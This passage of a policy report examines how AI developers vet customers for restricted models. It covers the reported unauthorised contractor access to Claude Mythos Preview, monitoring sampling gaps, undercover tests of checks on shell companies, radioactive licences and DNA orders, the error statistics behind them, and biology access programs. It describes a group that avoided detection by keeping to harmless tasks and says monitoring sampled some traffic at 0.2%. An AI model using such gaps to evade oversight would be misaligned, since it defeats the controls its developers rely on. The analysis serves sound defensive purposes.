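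Even if somebody obtained and resold a strictly vetted account, the business would be harder to run than an ordinary proxy service. If each of 20 buyers has a 5% chance per month of doing something that leads to a ban, the account has a 64% chance of being closed in the first month, and all the buyers lose access together. A reseller can replace an ordinary account within hours, but might need another testing firm to replace one with Red Team access.

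## The reported unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a small group reportedly used one of Anthropic's restricted models, Claude Mythos Preview, without a customer account. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic's customer checks, however strict, didn't apply to the group.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April and withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that Anthropic had used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Some older models can find many of the same flaws, though more slowly, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized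 users access to Claude Mythos*.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to roughly 50 organizations so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

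On June 2, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic says a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This shows how much the partners need the model but not how well they would guard it, so Anthropic also made each new organization meet security requirements before getting access. It has since moved Glasswing members into its Cyber Verification Program.

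### What Bloomberg reported and what Anthropic confirmed

Bloomberg reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. This is good evidence that the group had access, but much weaker evidence about everything it did with the model.

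The group reportedly combined one member's access as a contractor with information from an earlier data breach at another company. Bloomberg's source said the group used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The group reportedly kept to simple tasks, such as making websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. A small number of outside vendors help Anthropic develop its models, according to AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026).

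Anthropic gave a fuller account in August, in a report on the risks from its models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April. This gave them a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company learned of it from an outside tip.

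| | Bloomberg's report, April | Anthropic's statements, April | Anthropic's report, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had access | A handful of forum members, one of them a contractor's employee | Did not confirm | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| How long | Since the day of the announcement | Did not confirm | About two weeks for Mythos Preview |
| What they did | Regular use, but not for cybersecurity | Did not confirm | Used models outside their assigned work |
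| Other models | Yes, according to Bloomberg's source | Did not confirm | Yes |
| Wider damage | None reported | No sign of any beyond the vendor | No exposure of model weights or customer data |

The August account, as ai.rud.is summarizes it, doesn't mention Bloomberg, but the month, the model and the kind of route match, so the two accounts probably describe the same incident. Two weeks of access would also fit a start on or near the announcement date. The Next Web says the route stayed open for several weeks, which is possible if the route existed before it gave access to Mythos Preview.

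The accounts differ on who used the model. Bloomberg describes an online group that included one known contractor, while Anthropic describes only contractors. Both accounts could be accurate if the group's other members also worked for vendors. Otherwise, the model reached people who had no working relationship with Anthropic.

### Trustworthy customers and unvetted users

Vetting can support the claim that approved customers are trustworthy, but not that only they can reach the model. Even if Anthropic had judged all 50 Glasswing organizations perfectly, the contractor could still have gained access.

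To show that nobody else can reach the model, a developer must list every route to it and provide evidence that each one is closed to outsiders. For Mythos Preview, the list would have at least six entries.

| Route | Evidence the developer would need |
|---|---|
| Customers' employees | Names of the people with access at each company, and logs showing that nobody else used the model |
| The developer's own staff | Records of who used the model, with enough monitoring to catch misuse |
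| Contractors and vendors | Tests of whether their accounts can reach models outside their assigned work |
| Outside evaluators | Inspection of the systems on which they run the model |
| Cloud platforms | Tests showing that unapproved cloud customers can't reach the model, and limits on the platform's own staff |
| Government agencies | An agreed list of users and a duty to report unauthorized use |

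Customers' employees may be the largest group. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. Using the invented risk from the account takeover examples, 0.1% per person per year, a developer that counts 50 customers as 50 people would estimate about a 5% chance of at least one leak in a year. If those customers have 2,000 users in total, the chance is about 86%.

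A risk report that Anthropic published in April describes its own staff's heavy use of the model for coding, generating data and other work. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring of its models covered some kinds of internal traffic completely but sampled only 0.2% of others. If it sampled each request independently, and an employee made 100 harmful requests in traffic sampled at that rate, there would be an 82% chance that it examined none of them.

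Evaluators present a different problem, because they often need the least restricted version of a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards, got into real computer systems because somebody had misconfigured an outside evaluator's environment. No unauthorised person obtained the models, but the incidents show that the safety of giving evaluators access depends on systems Anthropic doesn't run.

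Glasswing members could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. American intelligence agencies also used it. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reports that the model found flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours, though the official he quotes cautioned that this didn't mean it could exploit them that quickly. Such agencies presumably guard their computers well, but a safety case should include what Anthropic knows about who uses the model there.

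### A route that Anthropic had left out

According to The Next Web, Anthropic now writes that its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Contractors use these platforms to rate and correct answers from Anthropic's models.

From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from these vendors ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. According to ai.rud.is, about 50,000 people used the platforms, and only the vendors had vetted them. These users had about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but it still raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

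The 50,000 people worked with Anthropic's models in general, so the figure isn't a count of those who could reach Mythos Preview. But it is far larger than any list of Glasswing partners, and these people would not appear in most of the safety argument for a restricted model. Anthropic had to change a published conclusion because of a route it hadn't counted.

A developer could fairly object to relying only on a list of access routes, since nobody can list every route and the missed ones cause the trouble. The developer could also put a check in front of the model itself that accepts requests for Mythos Preview only from people on a single approved list, whether they are bank employees, contractors or Anthropic engineers, which would leave one control to test.

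The check would have to cover every route to the model, though. The contractors' access ran through the vendor's environment, not the production API that customers use, so a check on that API would have missed it. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, similarly told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* also blames the practice of restricting a model through vendor environments instead of technical controls.

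### Did the short list contain the damage?

Anthropic can argue that restricting the model worked reasonably well. If it had released Mythos Preview to the public without strong safeguards, criminals could have used it on the first day. Instead, a handful of people reportedly used it to make websites for two weeks. They never got the model's weights, so Anthropic could still revoke their access.

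If the group really avoided cyberattacks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice, then Anthropic's monitoring also helped by deterring the most dangerous use, even though it didn't find the group.

But the group chose to behave this way, and others might not have. Someone who needs the model for a single attack has less reason to hold back, because losing access afterwards would matter little to him. A short list of approved customers reduces the number who could leak access, but it doesn't limit how many people a leak can reach. The group could have invited fifty friends, and as far as anyone outside Anthropic can tell, only their own caution stopped them.

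Restricting a model can also attract people to it. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos was effectively a challenge to get in. A safety case that assumes a fixed number of people will try to gain unauthorised access would not account for this effect.

### Did detection fail?

The case against Anthropic's detection is stronger. Unauthorised users had regular use of the model for about two weeks, and Anthropic found out because somebody told it. The 90-minute response made up less than half a percent of the total exposure. Detecting the group in half the time would have shortened the exposure by about a week, compared with 45 minutes for halving the response time.

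Misuse monitoring is meant to detect harmful requests, and a request to make a website isn't harmful, so Anthropic's monitoring could have been working as intended. But a developer can also monitor who is using a model, and that should be much easier for a restricted model. Nobody has to judge whether a request is malicious if it comes from a contractor whose job doesn't involve Mythos Preview. Anthropic either didn't check for such use or didn't act on it in time.

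The two arguments concern different parts of a safety case. The harm seems to have been small, which supports restricting access rather than releasing the model to everyone. The long delay counts against the claim that somebody will notice misuse in time, and a developer can't answer this objection by pointing out that these particular users were harmless.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a full record of what the group asked the model. The claim of harmless use comes mainly from Bloomberg's source, and a live demonstration can't rule out harmful requests on other days. If Anthropic has complete logs and they contain only requests for websites and similar tasks, the damage was small.

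It would also help to know whether anyone else used the same route. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get the model, China must already have it. He offered no direct evidence, and the forum had the advantage of a member who worked for a contractor. Still, a spy who found the route would have had good reason to keep quiet, and the public learned of this group only because someone talked to a reporter. Logs showing that every request came from the same few people would largely answer Lindner's claim.

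Anthropic could also say whether any of its systems had raised an alert before the tip. If an alert was waiting for a human reviewer, that would point to a shortage of staff, which is easier to fix than a failure to raise an alert.

The risk from this access also depended on the safeguards on the vendor's route. The biology classifiers were off on the feedback platforms for most of the year before the incident, but ai.rud.is doesn't say whether any cyber safeguards were running when the contractors reached Mythos Preview. If they were running and worked, a more malicious group would have run into refusals, but if they were off, only the group's own restraint kept it from using the model to attack somebody.

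## Undercover tests and the error rate of customer checks

Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors were using Mythos Preview without permission. A developer that approves the wrong customer may never get a tip, so it needs another way to find out how often its checks fail. It can estimate the false-negative rate, the share of malicious applicants who get through, by sending in test applicants it ought to reject and counting how many it approves. Researchers and government investigators have run such tests on regulators of radioactive material, makers of synthetic DNA and firms that set up companies.

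### Shopping for an anonymous company

Shell companies have no real business, and criminals use them to hide who owns money. Financial Action Task Force rules require a firm that sets one up to identify the real owner. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms do this by emailing them while posing as various customers, including would-be money launderers, corrupt officials and terrorist financiers.

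In the first round, in 2010 and 2011, the researchers made 7,146 approaches to 3,773 firms in more than 170 jurisdictions. The emails came from 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers assigned the customer profiles at random so they could compare how firms treated risky and ordinary customers.

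Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compare this round with a repeat ten years later, which involved more than 5,400 approaches. They count a firm as fully compliant if it asked for an authenticated copy of a photo ID, and partly compliant if it accepted an ordinary copy.

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
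| Full compliance | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Partial compliance | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Company offered without any ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |

(The published figures for the second round add up to slightly more than 100%.)

In the first round, 22% of the replies offered a company without requiring identification. A customer had to approach an average of about 11 firms to get such an offer in the first round and about ten in the second. Findley and colleagues think the difference may be too small to mean much, especially since the pool of firms had changed, but there was no visible improvement after a decade of stricter rules.

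These results are hard to interpret because many firms never replied. American firms ignored 78% of the emails, and 42% of the replies they did send offered a company without ID. A firm might stay silent because it distrusts the customer, but it might also be busy or never deal with foreigners. Under random assignment, firms refused risky and ordinary customers at similar rates, so the researchers concluded that suspicion explained only a small minority of the cases. According to BYU News, only two cues made firms more careful: an apparent link to terrorist financing and a mention of the American tax authority. Hints of bribery or corruption made them more likely to bend the rules.

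A developer testing its own program needs the same kind of comparison. If the program rejects 98% of malicious test applicants, its reviewers may be good at spotting them, or they may be rejecting nearly everybody. Testing similar but honest applicants as well would show which.

The study also compared firms' behavior in the first round with a score for each country's written regulations. The score accounted for about 17% of the variation in compliance. A developer's written policy may be a similarly poor guide to what its reviewers do in practice.

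The researchers never bought a company, so some firms might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. The study also tested only whether firms asked for identification, not whether they could recognize false documents.

### Fictitious firms and radioactive material

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, has tested the licensing of radioactive material three times. In 2007, GAO reported that its investigators had obtained a genuine license for a business that existed only on paper. According to a later GAO report, they then altered the license and used it to reach agreements to buy devices that together held a dangerous quantity of material.

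The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees these licenses, tightened its procedures. In the first half of 2015, GAO submitted three applications under different company names, and one succeeded, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, writes that GAO again altered the license and ordered from two companies, which could have given it twice the permitted quantity.

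In the third test, GAO set up five shell companies with counterfeit licenses instead of applying for a real one. Two sellers accepted the counterfeits, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. A third purchase failed because the license was recognizably fake. GAO's *Radioactive Materials* includes photographs of the delivered goods, which it calls high-risk. The goods were in the third of five danger categories, in which several hours of close contact could cause permanent injury but would be unlikely to kill.

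GAO recommended that sellers confirm such licenses with the regulator instead of trusting the document. AI developers have an advantage because they record approvals on their own servers, so a customer can't forge one by printing a document. The advantage shrinks when a cloud platform or a customer's administrator decides who gets access.

Three applications are far too few to estimate an error rate. With one success, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. But that success disproves any claim that a fictitious firm could not get a license. A good result on the application process can also mislead. By the third test, the investigators had found a way to buy the material without going through that process.

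### Orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check both the genetic sequence and the customer. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 of these companies with orders for DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, placed on behalf of an organization that does no laboratory experiments. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024), 36 companies shipped the DNA. The 36 included 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen orders voluntarily. Only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

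The results apply to the screening that companies used in October 2023, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. In *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt writes that his lab found it "surprisingly easy" to get the material, even from companies that check orders.

A small test can be convincing when the result is this bad, but a good result would have been much less convincing. Even if all 38 companies had refused, the true failure rate could still plausibly have been as high as 8%.

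The test doesn't give a separate error rate for customer checks. A company that fails to recognize a dangerous sequence may see no reason to look closely at the customer, so its customer check may not have been properly tested. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, says that experts hotly debated the test's method. Staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote the paper. They helped with one unpublished test and reviewed evidence from two others, and they say these tests support the general finding that screening is inadequate.

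Those tests remain secret so that attackers can't learn which companies are easiest to fool. AI developers could reasonably keep the details of their own tests secret for the same reason. They could still publish how many applications testers made, how many got through and what kind of attacker the testers imitated, and let an outside auditor see the rest.

*AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) summarizes an experiment that tested only customer checks. Acelas and colleagues gave human screeners and five AI models 41 customer profiles paired with simulated orders for dangerous sequences. The screeners had to check details such as affiliations, email domains, sanctions lists and publications. The best model's overall pass rate was 90%, and the humans' was about 80%. Screening cost $14.04 per customer when a human worked alone and $1.18 when a human reviewed the AI's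 report.

These percentages measure how well screeners carried out the tasks, so the humans' 20% failure rate doesn't mean that they would approve a fifth of malicious customers. Screeners also missed more warning signs in the email domains of Chinese customers, largely because researchers in China more often use personal addresses. The check can therefore be much weaker for one group than the average error rate indicates, and an attacker would benefit from imitating that group.

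*End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), describes a test design closer to what an AI developer needs. EBRC planned to invent customer profiles as well as sequences and submit them through companies' normal ordering systems, after consulting the companies and law enforcement on the framework.

### The new rules for DNA customers

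U.S. policy now includes tests of this kind. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and send red teams to test the suppliers and their screening software.

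The previous framework, from 2024, let suppliers attest to their own screening. IFP reports that independent tests then found some suppliers who claimed to screen did not do it well enough. Anthropic's cyber program relies on similar attestations for many of its customers' security controls.

The new policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher's institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years if the policy is broken, but the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the requirements, and NTI wants legislators to combine the bills into one that covers every supplier.

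*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays reactions gathered by *Science*, including one from Drew Endy of Stanford University. Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he wasn't sure NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Without that money, suppliers could hold a certificate that nobody has tested properly.

Other governments are moving in the same direction. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that American purchasing requirements may push foreign suppliers to screen as well. According to IFP, at least one German supplier had already adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

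### What the rate has to specify

OpenAI and Anthropic don't give error rates in their program descriptions. Tests in other industries can't supply those rates, because a firm that answers an email about a shell company does a very different job from a reviewer who vets penetration testers.

A developer that publishes its own error rate should make the claim specific enough to disprove. "Our false-negative rate is under 1%" is too vague because it doesn't specify the kind of malicious applicant. In the invented example of an employer check, 5% of impostors passed, but so did 90% of rogue professionals. A developer that tested only with impostors could truthfully report 5% and still approve most of the rogue professionals who applied.

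The figure also has to say whether it applies to each application or to each attacker, who may apply many times. It needs a period, because both the checks and the attackers change, and a confidence level, because a few lucky results can make a bad check look good. A useful claim might read like this:

*From January to June, an impostor with a budget of up to $30,000 had less than a 1% chance of approval per application for the higher tier, with 95% confidence. We allow two applications a year, so the chance per impostor was less than 2% a year.*

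A critic can then ask why the budget is capped at $30,000, or whether the developer would recognize a third application from the same person.

The developer should also not confuse this rate with the share of approved customers who are malicious. Suppose two malicious people and 10,000 honest ones apply, and the developer approves one of the malicious people and all of the honest ones. Then 99.99% of its approved customers are honest, although its false-negative rate is 50%.

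### How many tests are enough

Suppose that the true false-negative rate is *p* and that *n* testers apply independently. The chance that the developer rejects all of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* above which the chance of seeing no approvals in *n* tests is less than 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. With no approvals in 300 tests, the developer can claim a rate of under about 1%. To claim a rate of under 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 tests with no approvals.

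Each approval makes the claim more expensive to support.

| Test applicants approved | Upper bound after 300 tests | Tests needed for "under 1%" | Tests needed for "under 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | About 470 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.1% | About 630 | About 6,300 |

If a believable test applicant cost $2,000 to prepare (an invented figure), 300 would cost $600,000 and 3,000 would cost $6 million. A leading AI developer could afford either. But a tier for organizations that attack critical systems may get only a few hundred genuine applications a year, and reviewers would soon notice 3,000 unfamiliar new firms. A developer therefore can't realistically run enough tests to support a claim that the error rate for such a tier is under 0.1%.

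The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If ten testers each submit 30 nearly identical applications, all of a tester's applications may succeed or fail together. In that worst case, the developer has in effect run ten tests instead of 300, and the upper bound is about 26%. Varying the names on the applications won't help much if the same person prepares them all in the same way.

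### Repeated attempts

A low rate per application can still be a high rate per attacker. Someone with a 2% chance each time who applies every week for a year has about a 65% chance of getting in at least once:

1 − 0.98⁵² ≈ 0.65

A real attacker's attempts may not be independent. Suppose 2% of attackers have a false identity that always works and the other 98% have one that never does. The average chance per application is still 2%, but only 2% of attackers would get in even after a year of weekly attempts. If each tester applies only once, the developer can't tell this case from one in which every attempt has an independent 2% chance, so some testers need to try again after a rejection.

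Attackers also learn from rejections. If an attacker's chance of passing starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point after each rejection, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 49% of the time, compared with 18% if the chance stays at 2%. Explaining rejections is considerate to honest applicants, but it helps attackers learn faster. Comparing each application with earlier ones counteracts the learning, unless the attacker uses a new identity each time.

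Limiting the number of applications can require much less testing than proving that each one is very unlikely to succeed. Suppose a developer wants to show that an attacker has less than a 1% chance of approval per year. If the attacker can apply 52 times, the chance per application has to be below about 0.02%, and showing that would take about 15,500 tests with no approvals. If he can apply only twice, about 600 would be enough. A yearly limit could therefore save a lot of testing for Anthropic, which has a seven-day wait between applications, though honest firms would have fewer chances to correct their paperwork.

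An attacker who fails one company's check can also apply to another. IFP describes a model of DNA screening in which a buyer who fails may give up, attract police attention or try another company. In this model, screening achieved almost nothing when only a few companies did it, and its benefits rose quickly once more than 50% to 60% did. IFP wants at least 80% of companies to screen, without attackers knowing which ones do.

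*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) repeats a related target for 2030, that 90% of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If a buyer could quietly try ten suppliers, each with a 10% chance of missing the danger, he would succeed about 65% of the time. The target makes sense only if failed attempts have consequences, such as a report to the police. An AI developer that only rejects the request leaves the attacker free to try its competitors, and five developers with independent 2% error rates would give him nearly a 10% chance of succeeding.

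### What testers can't imitate

As in the Clymer ban evaluation, private testers generally can't forge a passport or use a stolen identity, so they may pass customer checks far less often than a criminal would.

A government body can sometimes go further. GAO used counterfeit licenses, and NIST will test DNA suppliers under a government policy. An AI developer could ask a public body with the legal authority to test its checks using specially issued documents that belong to nobody. But if those documents are genuine, the test still won't show whether the developer can detect a bad forgery.

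A developer could test its checks against rogue professionals by asking a genuine penetration tester to apply as if she secretly planned to misuse the model. She would submit exactly what an honest penetration tester submits, so the developer would approve her about as often as it approves honest ones. It already knows that rate, so it would learn nothing from her application. The test becomes useful after approval, when she makes suspicious requests targeting computers set up for the test and the developer measures how long it takes to notice.

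Test results also go out of date. Findley and colleagues repeated their study after a decade, but an AI developer would need to keep testing throughout the year because its checks and attackers can change within months.

### Why a clean record proves little

Instead of paying for tests, a developer might cite its own records, in which it has found almost no misuse by approved customers. This is weak evidence that its checks work, because malicious applicants are rare.

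Suppose that ten malicious people apply in a year and the developer approves 20% of them, or two on average. If it discovers only a quarter of the misusers it approves, each malicious applicant has a 5% chance of being approved and later discovered. Even with this very high error rate, the chance that the developer finds no mistakes all year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The developer also doesn't know how many malicious people applied, because attackers who gave up look much the same in its records as honest firms rejected for poor paperwork. Without that number, it can't calculate a false-negative rate, even if it eventually finds everyone who misuses the model. An undercover test avoids this problem because the developer knows how many applicants were fake.

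A discovered misuser is valuable evidence because the case shows a realistic way the checks can fail, which an invented applicant cannot fully do. The developer should treat the number of discovered cases as a minimum and try to estimate how many it missed.

### Comparing the methods

Besides undercover tests, a developer can seed its queue with invented applications, audit past approvals or ask experts.

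| Method | What it can measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Undercover tests | Whether an outsider can get all the way to working access | Attacks that require serious crimes |
| Seeded applications | How reviewers judge a large number of invented applicants | Weaknesses in any step that the seeds skip |
| Audits of past approvals | How often the evidence for an approved customer was false | Misusers with genuine evidence |
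| Expert judgement | Risks that nobody can lawfully test | Its own errors, unless someone compares it with results |

The developer seeds applications by adding invented ones to the queue without telling the reviewers. Seeding takes fewer resources than undercover testing, so it is the most practical way to reach hundreds of tests. But the seeds may have to skip the document check, which Persona runs for both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Persona stops 90% of impostors and reviewers reject 90% of the seeds, the developer can't multiply the two failure rates and claim that only 1% of impostors get through, because an impostor who is good enough to fool Persona may also be unusually good at fooling reviewers.

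An audit takes a random sample of approved customers and checks their evidence again more carefully, for instance by calling former clients. If 300 customers all pass, the developer can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of its approvals relied on false evidence that the audit would catch. In a program with 10,000 accounts, that could still mean nearly 100 accounts approved on such evidence. Audits are especially useful after a test has found a weakness, because the developer can look for real customers who were approved through the same weakness.

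Experts still have to estimate how often criminals would get past the checks. The developer can at least test their judgement by asking them to predict the results of undercover tests before it runs them. If they expect 1% of testers to get through and 8% do, their estimate for criminals deserves less trust.

### How a result should change the tiers

A false-negative rate becomes useful when the developer puts it into the formula for added risk. Suppose that 100 malicious people apply to a tier each year. After 300 clean tests, the developer should plan for up to one approval a year, and after 3,000, up to one every ten years. If it wants at most one unstopped misuser every 20 years, ignoring stolen accounts, it has two ways to get there:

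| Clean tests | Highest plausible approvals per year | Share of misusers that monitoring may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 50% |

The developer should decide before testing which results would justify unlocking which capabilities. An upper bound of 5% on the error rate might be acceptable for a malware analysis tier, where the safeguards still block most complete attacks, but not for a model that refuses almost nothing. If the tests can't show that the error rate is below the limit for a dangerous tier, the developer can unlock less, monitor more closely or reduce the number of attempts. It can also restrict the tier to organizations it has dealt with for years, though this shuts out small firms like Joanna's.

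When a tester gets through, the developer should pause approvals that rely on the same kind of evidence, audit past customers who used it and fix the check. It then has to restart its count of tests, since the earlier ones measured a different check. It also has to report the failed rounds, because otherwise it could repeat the tests until it passed by luck and publish only that round. If none of the fixes worked and the true error rate stayed at 1%, each round of 300 tests would have about a 5% chance of no tester getting through. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one such round would be about 40%.

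A developer should try every change on honest test applicants as well as impostors. If a stricter rule cuts the approval rate for impostors from 2% to 1% but also cuts the rate for honest small firms from 90% to 45%, an approval is no better evidence that an applicant is honest than it was before, because the developer has become half as likely to approve either group.

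## Biology access programs and the cost of gating to legitimate researchers

Customer checks can turn away honest small firms along with impostors, and in biology they can hinder much of the profession. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and had a less capable model answer them instead. Anthropic and OpenAI now both run programs that give more help to biologists who pass their checks.

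### Anthropic's programs for life scientists

According to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 standards, which set stricter protections for deploying and securing a model. Biology classifiers under the same safety policy now monitor requests to the Fable models. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Opus 5 answers it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

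Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company began with such a broad block because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and because the company did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. On August 7, it reported that fallbacks on biology questions had dropped by about 85%.

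The update mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as patients interpreting lab results, and gave clinicians more support. Fable 5 still fell back when asked about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers couldn't use it for their work. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash, so their questions would have looked much like those of someone planning a poisoning.

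Biologists who need more access can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. The program was invite-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs, but by late November Anthropic was telling life scientists to apply, as *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1.

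Anthropic also verifies scientists to give them cheaper access. *Expanding support for scientists* requires the applicant to be a principal investigator, the person who leads a research group, or the equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution, who can then add other members of the lab. Passing this check didn't lift any restrictions on biology, and verified biologists and chemists stayed limited to Opus models. Anthropic also warns applicants that free research credits don't exempt them from the usage policy. A verified biologist can therefore still get the same refusals as everyone else.

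### OpenAI's programs and GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI has several programs for biologists, all of them for organizations. One of them, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and what they plan to do. The models then give these institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still refuse to help with weapons.

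OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for a wider group. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on their organization's behalf, and the research must fit the institution's mission. Acceptable work includes vaccine development, genomics, public health, supervised teaching and the assessment of life science investments, but each customer may do only the work it described in its application.

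To guard against dishonest employees, OpenAI's form also asks the organization to attest that it has a way to report misconduct, controls such as regular access reviews and background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organization must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorized access or misuse. As in OpenAI's cyber program, it must also cover OpenAI's liability for misuse of its credentials, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this.

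GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life science model, is also available only to approved organizations. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) describes Rosalind Biodefense, a program OpenAI launched in May 2026. OpenAI pays for selected developers to use GPT-Rosalind to build defensive tools, for instance to detect outbreaks early or model how a disease spreads. It also opened the model to some American and allied government bodies for work such as planning outbreak responses.

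| Program | Who can get access | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Approved life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| OpenAI's special access program | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organizations | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biology work |
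| GPT-Rosalind | Vetted organizations | OpenAI's most capable biology model |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Selected developers of defensive tools, and selected government partners | GPT-Rosalind, with OpenAI paying for the developers' access |

The early participants were well-established institutions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combined GPT-Rosalind with its supercomputers to design medical countermeasures, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to add it to a system for engineering proteins. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines, used GPT-Rosalind in its effort to develop vaccines within 100 days, including one for an Ebola strain that had no licensed vaccine.

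### Records for biological design tools

Some AI tools design proteins or genetic sequences instead of answering questions. A company that makes synthetic DNA may then receive an order for a sequence nobody has seen before, and it can't easily tell whether the designer wanted a medicine or a toxin.

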